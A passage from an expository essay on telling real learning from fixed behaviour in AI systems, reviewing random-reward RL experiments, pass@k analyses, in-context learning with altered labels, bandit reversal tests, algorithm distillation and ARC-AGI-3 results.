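In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. They used the checkpoint from 50 billion tokens into mid-training, which scored 20.5% on the test. In one version, the usual instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning still surrounded the nonsense. In the other, the whole prompt was nonsense. All rewards were random, and the test still used real problems:

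| Training questions (32 runs each) | Best final score | Average final score | Runs that gained over 10 points | Runs that ended at 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real problems | 78.0% | 14.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Random tokens with the maths instruction | 68.5% | 17.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens only | 23.0% | 20.4% | 0 | 0 |

One model therefore went from about 20% to 68.5% after training on nonsense questions with meaningless rewards. But runs with the instruction got three points worse on average. Without the instruction, every test score during training was between 14.5% and 23%.

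The instruction clearly made the scores less stable. With it, 16 of the 32 runs changed by more than ten points, up or down, while none did without it. It is unclear whether the instruction made improvement more likely, since the difference between four successes and none could easily be chance. The two sets of random tokens also differed slightly, because the researchers removed digits and words such as "solve" from the version without the instruction.

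By one measure, the weights moved slightly further without the instruction than with it. An observer could have detected a change in both cases by comparing the weights alone, but in only one case by looking at the scores alone.

The same thing happened with Qwen2.5-7B. After training on random tokens with the instruction, its eight runs ended between 0% and 91.5%, while without the instruction they stayed between 43% and 51%. This suggests that random updates affect a model's mathematics mainly when the prompt gets it to attempt mathematics.

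### The best run and the average run

Some of Mao and colleagues' plots show the best run at each checkpoint. These plots show what random rewards can lead to, but an observer needs the average to know their usual effect. Picking the best run also requires the answer key, so it brings back information that the random rewards had removed. Mao and colleagues say that choosing one of eight runs adds at most three bits of information, but even one bit is enough to choose between a perfect model and a useless one.

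The choice of when to measure can mislead in the same way. Of 96 runs trained with random rewards from mid-training checkpoints, 35 scored at least 50% at some point, but only 15 of those still did at the end. One run on unrelated questions reached 86% at step 300 and had fallen back to 22.5% by step 500.

Even the 15 lasting gains depended on how the researchers scored the answers. The main scoring program accepted a correct number in various formats, so the models' scores rose as they got more numbers right, even though they weren't following the instructions. When the answer had to appear on its own line in the requested form, all 15 models fell below 50%, and 11 scored zero.

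### How much of a rise comes from the feedback

Random rewards can change a model's weights and raise its score even though they contain no information about which answers are right. The policy then wasn't fixed, and the model may really have got better at the test, but it didn't improve by learning from its rewards which answers were right.

A tester can estimate how much the information in correct rewards contributed by subtracting the average gain with random rewards from the average gain with correct ones. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the difference is 29.1 − 21.4 = 7.7 points. For OLMo-2 at the end of pre-training, on Mao and colleagues' arithmetic problems, it is 79.5 − 4.3 = 75.2 points. Both models improved a lot with correct rewards, but only OLMo-2 needed them for most of its gain.

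Qwen may have learned more from correct rewards than the 7.7-point difference measures. For example, correct rewards could have taught it to use code more often, even though random rewards would have had the same effect. The subtraction shows only how much lower the score would have been without the information in correct rewards, so it leaves out any learned change that random rewards could also have produced.

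The estimate also requires several runs of each kind, because Mao and colleagues' 32 runs with random rewards and real problems ended between 0% and 78%.

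## Whether the system gained an ability or used one it had

Correct rewards raised OLMo-2's score far more than random ones did, so the model learned from its feedback. It might have become able to solve problems it could not solve before, or more reliable at problems it already solved occasionally. Either change would raise its average score. The difference matters when predicting what a system can do, because an ability that shows up once in a hundred attempts is available to any user who makes a hundred attempts.

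### Counting attempts with pass@k

Researchers usually approach the question by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@64 of 47% and a pass@256 of 92%. The pass@k for a whole test is the average over its problems.

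The tester doesn't know $p$ and has to estimate pass@k from a sample. Suppose a model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ of them succeed. The standard estimate, which Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2021, is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ attempts that contain no success. With ten attempts, two successes and $k = 5$, there are 252 selections, and 56 of them contain only failures. Pass@5 is therefore $1 - 56/252$, or 0.78. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives 0.67. This shortcut is too low on average, because underestimating $p$ lowers the result more than an equal overestimate raises it.

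Plotting pass@k against $k$ for a model before and after training can give two curves that cross. Imagine a test of 100 problems. Before training, the model solves each of them on 5% of attempts. Training raises this to 50% for 60 problems and lowers it to zero for the other 40:

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 19% | 56% | 96% |
| After training | 30% | 56% | 60% | 60% |

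The trained model is six times as good on a single attempt, but the untrained model solves more problems when each model gets 18 or more attempts. If training had raised the chance of success on every problem, the trained model would be ahead for every number of attempts $k$. So if the two models' curves cross, and not just by chance, training must have made the model worse at some of the problems.

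### Evidence that training narrows what a model can reach

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such crossings in mathematics, programming and questions about images. They compared each base model with the same model after reinforcement learning. For mathematics they used Qwen and Llama models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Both versions of a model got the same prompt, without worked examples, and up to 16,384 tokens per answer.

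The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the largest base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training questions solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) gradually fell. An observer who tracked only pass@1, the usual measure, would have seen steady improvement.

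With hundreds of attempts, a model might also be right by luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one within 256 attempts 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to problems it solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. For AIME 2024, five of the six problems they could judge had at least one soundly reasoned solution. For GSM8K, a set of school word problems, 24 of 25 did. The programming results had the same pattern, and a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

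They concluded that the trained models' ways of reasoning were already present in the base models. On AIME 2024, the base model solved nearly every problem that its trained version solved. They also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's answers, and found the answers typical of what the base model tends to write. That check used only two problems with 16 answers each, so it is weaker evidence than the crossing curves.

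A model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, served as a positive control. It had a higher pass@k than its base model at every number of attempts, so pass@k can detect an expansion in what a model can solve.

### How much of the gain the base model can supply

If training mostly makes old abilities more reliable, a small nudge might produce much of the same gain in the base model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested several nudges on Qwen3-4B-Base with 120 AIME problems. Their trained model started nearly every answer with "Alright", which the base model seldom did. When they forced the base model to start with this word and write the rest itself, its score rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, or 35% of the gain from training. "Alright" contains no mathematics, so the base model must already have been capable of that part of the improvement.

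The rest of the gain is harder to classify. In another experiment, the base model wrote the answer, but the researchers substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions affected about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Simple rules worked much less well. To imitate the trained model's self-checking, the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, and its score fell to 4.5%. The trained model had evidently learned when to make such choices, but it's not obvious whether that is a new ability or better use of an old one.

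The scores over many attempts came from a separate, larger run:

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Base model with substituted tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |

The first two curves meet at 256 attempts but don't clearly cross. The combination solved more than the trained model alone, so some of what that model learned in training was more useful than its own curve suggests. The combination's lead over the base model was also about six points, but the 95% interval just includes zero. Zhang and colleagues add that no finite number of attempts reveals everything a model could produce.

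Part of a gain in score may have little to do with solving problems. Testers limit the length of answers, and a model that runs out of tokens scores zero even if its reasoning was correct up to that point. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 published models with the models they were trained from and divided each change in score into three parts. "Finishing" is answering before the tokens run out, "reliability" is being right more often after finishing, and "reach" is solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time.

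With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. On the problems where training had helped most at the lower limit, the starting models' score rose from 44% to 80% with 64,000 tokens, above the trained models' 68%. Where the starting models already had enough tokens, most of the gain came from reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of four test sets.

With only eight attempts per problem, Yang also had to allow for chance. If two identical models each solve a problem on 10% of attempts, the first fails all eight times with probability 43%, and the second succeeds at least once with probability 57%. The second model therefore has a 25% chance of appearing to have gained an ability, and so does the first. Yang subtracted the number of problems that only the starting model solved, which cancels this effect on average. A follow-up checked more directly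 for gained abilities, using 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved. Resampling or reading the solutions confirmed only five of these apparent gains (3.5%).

### Expansion under a curriculum or an earlier start

Ordinary reinforcement learning might not extend what a model can do, because a group of answers with equal rewards produces no update. The model therefore learns nothing from a question it always gets wrong.

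Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training question and sorted the questions by how many attempts it needed for its first success. They then picked ten questions that the model solved only after many attempts and ten that it didn't solve at all, and trained it on a teacher's solutions to those twenty. Next, they continued with reinforcement learning on questions of suitable difficulty. After three such rounds, pass@256 had risen by an average of 9.8 points across five models, compared with a fall of 0.5 points with plain reinforcement learning.

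The five base models left a total of 538 test problems unsolved after 256 attempts. The curriculum models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the base models had solved, which left 350 unsolved. A split of 226 to 38 is far too lopsided to be chance, but the experiment didn't show what caused it, because the researchers compared the curriculum only with the base models and plain reinforcement learning, neither of which used the teacher's solutions. The teacher may have supplied the new ability and reinforcement learning only made it reliable, which would fit what Yue and colleagues found about learning from a stronger model.

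Some of the problems may have been within the base models' ability. One of the five base models, an eight-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length, solved only 16.7% of AIME 2024 problems within 256 attempts, although DeepSeek had reported 86% for it on a single attempt. The length limit, the prompt or the scoring probably explains a gap that large, so some of the apparent expansion could be what Yang calls finishing.

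The order of training may matter too. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints along the way. At the 4-billion-token checkpoint, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% and also raised pass@32 considerably. When the model was trained in the usual order, first on written solutions and then with reinforcement learning on the same questions, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the written solutions had already taught the model what it could learn from those questions, so reinforcement learning could do little except sharpen what the model had learned.

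That can't fully explain the earlier results, because in their mathematics experiments Yue and colleagues had also applied reinforcement learning directly to pre-trained models, without first training them on written solutions. But those models had seen far more text, and a model that has barely started training has more left to discover. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, where many of Yue and colleagues' trained models would still have been ahead. Some training runs from the earliest checkpoints failed to improve. The published results leave these out, so they show what reinforcement learning can do at that stage, but not what it usually does.

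### Expansion in search agents

An agent that can search has access to information that a model answering from memory doesn't, so it might have more to discover in training. In *KARL* (2026), Databricks tested this with agents that search collections of documents. One task is to write reports on biomedical questions, scored by how many of the required facts they contain. After three rounds of training, the agent's average score on one attempt matched the base model's best score in eight attempts, and its best score in two attempts exceeded the base model's best in 16.

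Databricks also looked at questions from another task that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. After training, the agent solved 37.2% of them at least once but not every time. It hadn't trained on these questions, because the developers had removed every question that the base model always or never solved.

However, 16 failed attempts are too few to show that a question was beyond the base model. A model that solves a question on 3% of attempts has a 61% chance of failing 16 times in a row. If the base model had that success rate on all the failed questions, another 16 attempts at each would solve about 39% of them, roughly as many as the trained agent solved. Many of the questions were probably harder than that, in which case training did contribute. Testing the base model a second time would show how much of the change to expect without training. The improvement in the best-of-$k$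 scores is harder to attribute to chance, but the curves might still cross at larger $k$, as they did for Yue and colleagues.

### The PASS@(k,T) study

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, varied both the number of attempts, $k$, and the number of searches allowed in each attempt, $T$. They call the resulting measure PASS@(k,T), which is ordinary pass@k when $T = 0$. They included $T$ because some questions seem to require several searches in a row. To find the nationality of a film's director, for instance, an agent first has to find out who directed the film. If it can search only once, repeating the attempt may not help.

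The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by imitation of correct search sequences. They then tested each version on 100 new questions of the two-step kind, with 64 attempts per question. With up to five searches per attempt, the results were:

| Attempts per question | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36.3% | 53.5% | 67.5% | 77% |
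| Reinforcement learning | 33.5% | 54.1% | 69.0% | 81% |
| Imitation | 27.4% | 48.9% | 64.1% | 73% |

Reinforcement learning made the agent slightly worse when it had one attempt and better when it had many, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found. A tester who looked only at single attempts would have concluded that the training had failed.

The difference at 64 attempts is small, though. The trained agent solved five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. If each of those six questions were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen 22% of the time. The two kinds of training differ more clearly. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the one trained by imitation missed, and missed only one that the other solved. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the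 time. Each figure comes from one training run, so another run might have turned out differently.

Zhai and colleagues define an expansion as solving a problem that the base model couldn't solve with any number of attempts. Their experiment can't establish that, because a model with a 1% chance of answering a question on each attempt has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts. Also, not all the questions needed two searches. The base model answered 67 of the 100 within 64 attempts when it could search only once, presumably by recalling the missing fact or guessing.

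Their own analysis of how the agent changed is also evidence against a new ability. They conclude that training made the agent favour search strategies that the base model already used, and added few new ones. On the five newly solved questions, the base model usually found the right intermediate fact but then failed to use it properly. The trained agent's first searches were nearly the same, but it copied the fact directly into its next search.

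### A flat reward with rising success over many attempts

Over the last 150 of the 1,000 training steps, the average reward showed no upward trend, but the share of two-step questions the agent solved within 64 attempts rose from 78% to 81%. Zhai and colleagues take this as a sign that late training was still extending what the agent could do.

Such a combination is possible. Suppose that training lowers an agent's success rate on one question from 95% to 65% and raises it from 0% to 3% on ten others. The average doesn't change. But each of the ten questions now has an 86% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, so the agent should solve between eight and nine more questions on average. An observer who plotted only the average success rate would see a flat line and might infer a fixed policy.

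The scores are weak evidence that this happened here. The agent went from 78 correct answers to 81. At best, it gained three correct answers and lost none, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven 25% of the time. If it gained five and lost two, the evidence would be weaker still. Over the same 150 steps, its score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 85% to 84%, a drop too small to suggest that it had lost an ability.

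The flat reward is equally uncertain. Each step used only two questions with eight attempts each, and the success rate in a single step ranged from 0% to 94%. Each half of the 150 steps contains 150 question visits. If success rates vary between questions with a standard deviation of 40 points, which is a guess, the average would have to change by about nine points between the halves to stand out from the noise. The data therefore fit an agent that was also improving on single attempts, or one that had stopped improving altogether.

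### Eliciting and creating an ability

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that the two sides need a clearer definition of what a model can already do. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so in the strictest sense a base model can already produce every solution. They propose to ask instead what it can produce in practice, with limited attempts, search and training. Post-training elicits an ability when it makes something within that range more likely, and creates one when it brings something new into the range.

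Their argument starts from a common form of reinforcement learning that penalises a model for moving away from its base model. If training finds the best balance between the reward and the penalty, the new probability of an answer $y$ is

$$q(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $p_0(y)$ is the answer's probability under the base model, $R(y)$ is its reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^5$, or about 148:

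| Chance of a right answer before training | Chance after training | Within 256 attempts before | Within 256 attempts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 0.03% | 4% |

The same training makes the first problem appear solved but leaves the system almost as unlikely to solve the second as before. On a test that allows only one attempt per problem, success on the first could easily be mistaken for a new ability, although 256 attempts before training would usually have shown that the system could already solve it.

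Li and Liu think that creating an ability takes something more, such as a search that saves partial progress, a check on intermediate steps or new information from outside. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds about six times in a million. But if a program checks every step and lets the model retry until it is right, the model needs about 33 single-step tries on average. This could explain why results for agents, which get information back as they go, might differ from results for models that write an answer in one go. It also means that the training method alone doesn't show whether an ability was created, since imitation can create one if the examples contain something the model couldn't have found, and reinforcement learning may only elicit one the model already had.

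The definition's weakness is that it depends on the number of attempts allowed. If the base model solves a question on 3% of attempts, the question will often be out of reach with 16 attempts but will almost never be out of reach with 256. The same training could therefore count as creation in Databricks' experiment and as elicitation in Yue and colleagues'. Li and Liu acknowledge that there is no single way to measure what is within reach. Observers who haven't agreed on the number of attempts can agree on every result and still disagree about whether the ability is new.

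Small changes can also add up. If a developer repeats the training in the table three times, starting each time from the latest model, the one-in-a-million answer ends up with a 77% chance. Each round only reweights what the previous model could do, but the final model can usually do something that was out of reach at the start. The formula also assumes that training can take every possible answer into account. In practice, a model with 16 attempts per question would almost never produce a one-in-a-million answer, so the first round would have nothing to reward and would achieve nothing.

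The most useful part of the proposal for an observer is the instruction to state a budget. Someone else can check the claim that "the trained model solves 20 problems that the base model didn't solve in 256 attempts", but not the claim that "the model has learned to reason".

### Frozen models given examples

Demski's distinction between learning a new task and locating a known one also applies to frozen models whose prompts contain examples. Early experiments tested which was happening by altering the examples.

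In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Sewon Min and colleagues gave language models examples with random labels, so a film review might be marked "positive" or "negative" regardless of what it said. Across a range of classification and multiple-choice tests, accuracy was usually no more than about five points lower than with correct labels, and still well above accuracy without examples. Like training with random rewards, these examples improved the score without indicating which answers were right. They seem to have helped mainly by showing the models what the questions looked like and which answers were allowed.

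In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels instead, so that every positive review had the label "negative". A model that follows such examples will score below 50% if its answers are marked by the labels' usual meanings. The reversal had little effect on small models, but large ones followed it. One OpenAI model's score fell from about 90% with normal labels to below 25% with reversed ones. Larger models were also better at using arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar".

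A single model of task location can produce both of these results. Suppose a system considers only two tasks, normal labels and reversed labels, and initially treats normal labels as 1,000 times as likely. Suppose it also allows for one label in ten being a mistake. Each reversed example then multiplies the odds in favour of the reversed task by nine. After four examples the odds have grown by a factor of 6,561, so the system switches. Random labels favour each task about equally often and mostly cancel out, so the system usually stays with the normal task. Following reversed labels therefore shows that a model uses the labels, but it isn't evidence of learning a new task, since the model could already tell positive reviews from negative ones.

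These experiments used models that are now several generations old. Adrian de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested newer models on formal tasks, such as deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones. De Wynter argues that improving from examples counts as learning in the mathematical sense. More examples generally improved accuracy, and with many examples, the choice of model and the wording of the prompt mattered less. But accuracy differed widely between formally similar tasks, and it fell when the test questions came from a different distribution than the examples. De Wynter concluded that models do learn from examples but have a limited ability to generalise to unfamiliar tasks.

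Invented rules make a stricter test, because a model can't have memorised the answers. In tests of this kind, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, improved up to about 32 examples. The smallest models didn't improve, which suggests that they weren't using the examples to work out the rule, at least at that level of difficulty. GPT-5's long rise is more informative than a quick jump, because a model that only had to recognise one of a few familiar rules could stop improving much sooner. If the answers are yes or no, each example can at best halve the number of possible rules, so ten well-chosen examples are enough to pick one rule out of about a thousand. But a slow rise could also come from a model that chooses from a short list of rules and makes poor use of each example.

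An invented rule may still consist of familiar parts. "Reverse the word, then remove the vowels" might be a new combination, but both operations probably appeared in the model's training data. Whether combining them counts as a new ability is a matter of definition, as it was for the trained models. A tester can find out what the examples contributed by shuffling the answers among them, which keeps the format but removes the rule. If the correct examples raise the score and the shuffled ones don't, the model got information about the rule from the examples.

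Pass@k can be misleading in such a test if the questions are yes-or-no. Guessing gets a question right at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time, so nearly every model would appear to know the rule already. The tester can avoid this by counting an attempt as successful only if the model answers a whole set of questions correctly. With a set of 20, a guesser would succeed about once in a million attempts.

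## Changing the rules and following the individual choices

Shuffling the answers in a prompt is a small experiment on the system. Experiments like this can distinguish a learner from a fixed policy even when their scores have been the same so far, because the two may respond differently when the task changes. If an experiment is impossible, the record of individual choices is often more informative than the scores.

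### Swapping which lever pays

A reversal test changes which action is rewarded more often, without warning, and checks whether the system changes its choices to match. For example, the test could use two levers that give a reward on 80% and 20% of pulls, and swap these rates after trial 100. The average reward of a player that always pulls the first lever would then fall from 0.80 to 0.20 per trial for the rest of the test.

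The repeat-or-switch player had an 80% chance of choosing the better lever before the swap. On the first trial afterwards it still has an 80% chance of choosing that lever, which now pays 20%, so it earns

$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$$

That trial's result already reflects the new payoffs. On the next trial the player has an 80% chance of being at the lever that is now better, and its expected reward is back to 0.68. The player that keeps a tally takes much longer:

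| Average reward | Just before the swap | 1st trial after | 2nd | 50th | 100th | 150th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull the first lever | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Repeat or switch | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Keep a tally | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.79 |

After 100 trials, the better lever typically leads by 60 votes. Once the payoffs change, that lead shrinks by an average of 0.6 votes per trial, so the tally player needs about another 100 trials to change levers. An observer who stopped 50 trials after the change would probably have called the tally player a fixed policy, though it had been the best of the three at using feedback while the payoffs stayed the same.

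The tally player recovers slowly because it assumes that the payoffs never change. A player that also knew the two payoff rates but assumed a 1% chance of a swap before every trial could never be more than 99% sure which lever was better, and four losses in a row would always be enough to make it switch levers. So a slow recovery may only mean that the system had good reason to expect stable rules.

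Adding a player's average earnings before and after the swap gives a simple check for a memoryless policy. A player that pulls the first lever with probability $q$, whatever has happened, earns an average of $0.2 + 0.6q$ before the swap and $0.8 - 0.6q$ afterwards, which always add up to 1. The repeat-or-switch player's two averages add up to 1.36 once the dip is over, which no memoryless policy could achieve in the long run. The averages of the player that switches after a win and repeats after a loss add up to only 0.64, because its response to feedback lowers its earnings.

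The check works only if the player can't detect the swap except through its rewards. A player that changes levers on trial 101 because it counts trials, or because a light comes on, would recover without using its rewards. The experimenter can prevent this by choosing the moment of the swap at random and giving no other signal.

Even a large dip is easy to miss if it lasts only one trial. To detect the repeat-or-switch player's fall from 0.68 to 0.32 with 80% power, the observer needs about 26 swaps, comparing the trial before each swap with the trial after it. Following individual choices is quicker, because if neither player makes mistakes, the observer needs only one loss to tell "always pull the first lever" from repeat-or-switch.

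A reversal test can therefore show whether a system uses its feedback, but recovery doesn't show that the system is sophisticated. The repeat-or-switch player recovered first, and it follows a fixed rule that remembers only one trial. To test for more than this, the experimenter can choose a change that the simple rule can't follow, such as making the better lever alternate on every trial. Repeat-or-switch then usually chooses the lever that was better on the previous trial, and its average reward stays at 0.32. A system whose reward climbs towards 0.80 must have picked up the alternation.

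### Withdrawing the feedback

The experimenter can also leave the levers unchanged and stop showing the player its results. A fixed policy that ignores feedback will behave as before. The repeat-or-switch rule requires a result to act on, so the experimenter can give it the outcome of a coin toss in place of the real result. The rule then repeats or switches at random, and its average reward falls from 0.68 to 0.50.

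Whether the test detects learning depends on when it starts. A tally player with a lead of 60 votes would hardly ever lose that lead within 100 coin tosses, so it would keep earning 0.80 and look as if it had never used feedback. The test would have worked if the false results had begun on the first trial, with levers the player hadn't tried. The tally player would then earn 0.50, while a copy given true results would climb towards 0.80.

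Withholding feedback may itself change behaviour, as it might have done when Kuchibhotla and colleagues took away the mice's water tube. Deciding feedback by coin toss keeps the task looking the same, but it can mislead a learner into abandoning a good choice. Running both versions helps, since a system that ignores feedback should do equally well in each.

Withdrawing the results can also serve as a control for a reversal test. If the experimenter swaps the levers and hides the results at the same time, no system should be able to recover. A system that does recover is getting information about the swap from somewhere else.

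### A network trained on records of learning

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained a network to behave like a learner by giving it records of learning to imitate. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, first ran ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms on thousands of separate tasks. They saved each run's whole history, from its first clumsy attempts to its near-perfect last ones. Then they trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict every action from the history before it. Training minimised

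$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

where $n$ is the task, $t$ is the time step, $h$ is the history and $o$ is the current observation. Because play improved over the course of each history, a network that predicts well has to produce slightly better play than it finds in its context.

After training, the researchers kept the weights fixed and let the network act on new tasks, with only its own actions, observations and rewards as context. One task, Dark Room, is a grid of 81 squares with an invisible goal. The agent observes its position and gets a reward when it stands on the goal, and after 20 steps it goes back to the middle. The network improved from episode to episode in Dark Room and every other task. A harder version, with an invisible key and an invisible door, has 6,561 possible tasks. The network trained on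 fewer than 2,000 of them, yet its play became nearly optimal on tasks that were mostly new to it.

For comparison, Laskin and colleagues trained a network in the same way on expert play only. In most tasks it failed to explore or improve, probably because an expert goes straight to the goal, so records of expert play contain no examples of searching for it.

They also filled both networks' contexts with play from a half-trained agent. The expert-trained network improved slightly on that play and then levelled off, while the other kept improving until it was nearly optimal. Filling a system's context with mediocre behaviour is a useful test in general, because an imitator will continue at that level and a learner should improve on it.

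Another experiment reversed the pattern of rewards between training and testing. In 95% of the training problems, rewards were more likely on the odd-numbered levers out of ten, and in 95% of the test problems they were more likely on the even-numbered ones. The network trained on learning histories did almost as well as the algorithm that had produced those histories. A network trained by the RL² method of Duan and colleagues could learn problems like those in its training but did worse on the reversed ones. So a system can adapt to a change of rules within one family of tasks but do worse when the family itself changes.

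The network also needed a context covering two to four episodes to learn a near-optimal procedure, though the first signs of improvement appeared when it covered about one. A much shorter context doesn't include enough of the previous episode for the network to improve on it.

### Rewards and rule changes inside a language model's context

Researchers have since tried reinforcement learning in context with ready-made language models, which can receive rewards as text. *TR-ICRL* (Jiang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) mentions work from 2025 on scientific experiments, creative writing and olympiad mathematics. Its own method is for questions without supplied answers. The method finds similar questions, has the model answer each one eight times, and treats the most common answer as correct. The model reads whether its answer matched, writes a comment on its reasoning, and goes on to the next question.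 After up to ten of these steps, it answers the original question, again by majority vote.

Without any weight updates, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 34.8% to 55.3% on AMC, a set of competition problems, and from 7.9% to 18.8% on AIME 2024. But scores tended to fall in the later steps, and another model, Qwen3-8B, was below its starting score on AMC at steps 6 and 10. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the growing context, in which old and contradictory material distracts the model. An observer who compared only the first and last steps might miss a rise in between.

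The rewards here depend only on whether an answer agreed with the majority, so part of the gain might come from the worked examples or from voting. Choosing dissimilar questions made the method less effective, which shows that the content of the context matters. Shuffling the "right" and "wrong" messages would test more directly whether the model uses the rewards.

Examples from before a sudden change of rules can also interfere with predictions after it. Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, trained small transformers to predict a number from two others, given some examples. Each training sequence followed a single formula, either linear or quadratic. In the test, the formula changed partway through from one kind to the other. Having more linear examples before the change made the transformers' quadratic predictions worse. Additional quadratic examples reduced the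 error, but each helped less than the one before.

This resembles the tally player's slow recovery, and the cause may be similar, since the formula never changed within a sequence during the networks' training. Recovery was fastest in networks whose training ended with the kind of formula they had to switch to, and worst in those trained on a random mixture. The researchers caution that these results don't transfer directly to large language models. Still, a tester who gives a model 50 examples of one rule and three of another shouldn't infer a fixed policy from its failure to switch.

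### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

A tester can start with rules that the system has no way of knowing, instead of changing the rules partway through. The ARC Prize Foundation did this in a test of 135 original games, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the earlier ones introduced.

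The score depends on how few actions the player needs. If a typical successful human takes $h$ actions on a level and the system takes $a$, the system's score for that level is roughly

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a limit slightly above human performance. A system that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished on their first encounter.

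These rules make it hard for a fixed policy to score well by luck. By the foundation's standard, random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, although the opening levels are easier, and random play wins one of them once in 355 tries. But a fixed policy prepared for a particular game can do very well. The foundation published a program that scores 100% on the 25 public games by replaying human moves, so a perfect score on those games doesn't require learning. The official results come from games that the foundation keeps private.

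A model's score can also depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to a test and manages its memory. Researchers designed some harnesses for a few public games. With one of these harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game, and 0% without it. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness's developers presumably supplied much of the strategy that worked on the first game.

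When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on private games and used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Both results come from a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard set-up, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026.

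The difference between the two set-ups is in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one preserves its internal reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. For GPT-6 Astra, the effect depended on how much reasoning the model did per move:

| Reasoning effort | Own notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
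| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When the model had only its notes, it did much better if it thought longer. Thinking longer made almost no difference when its reasoning was preserved, perhaps because it no longer had to work out the same things again.

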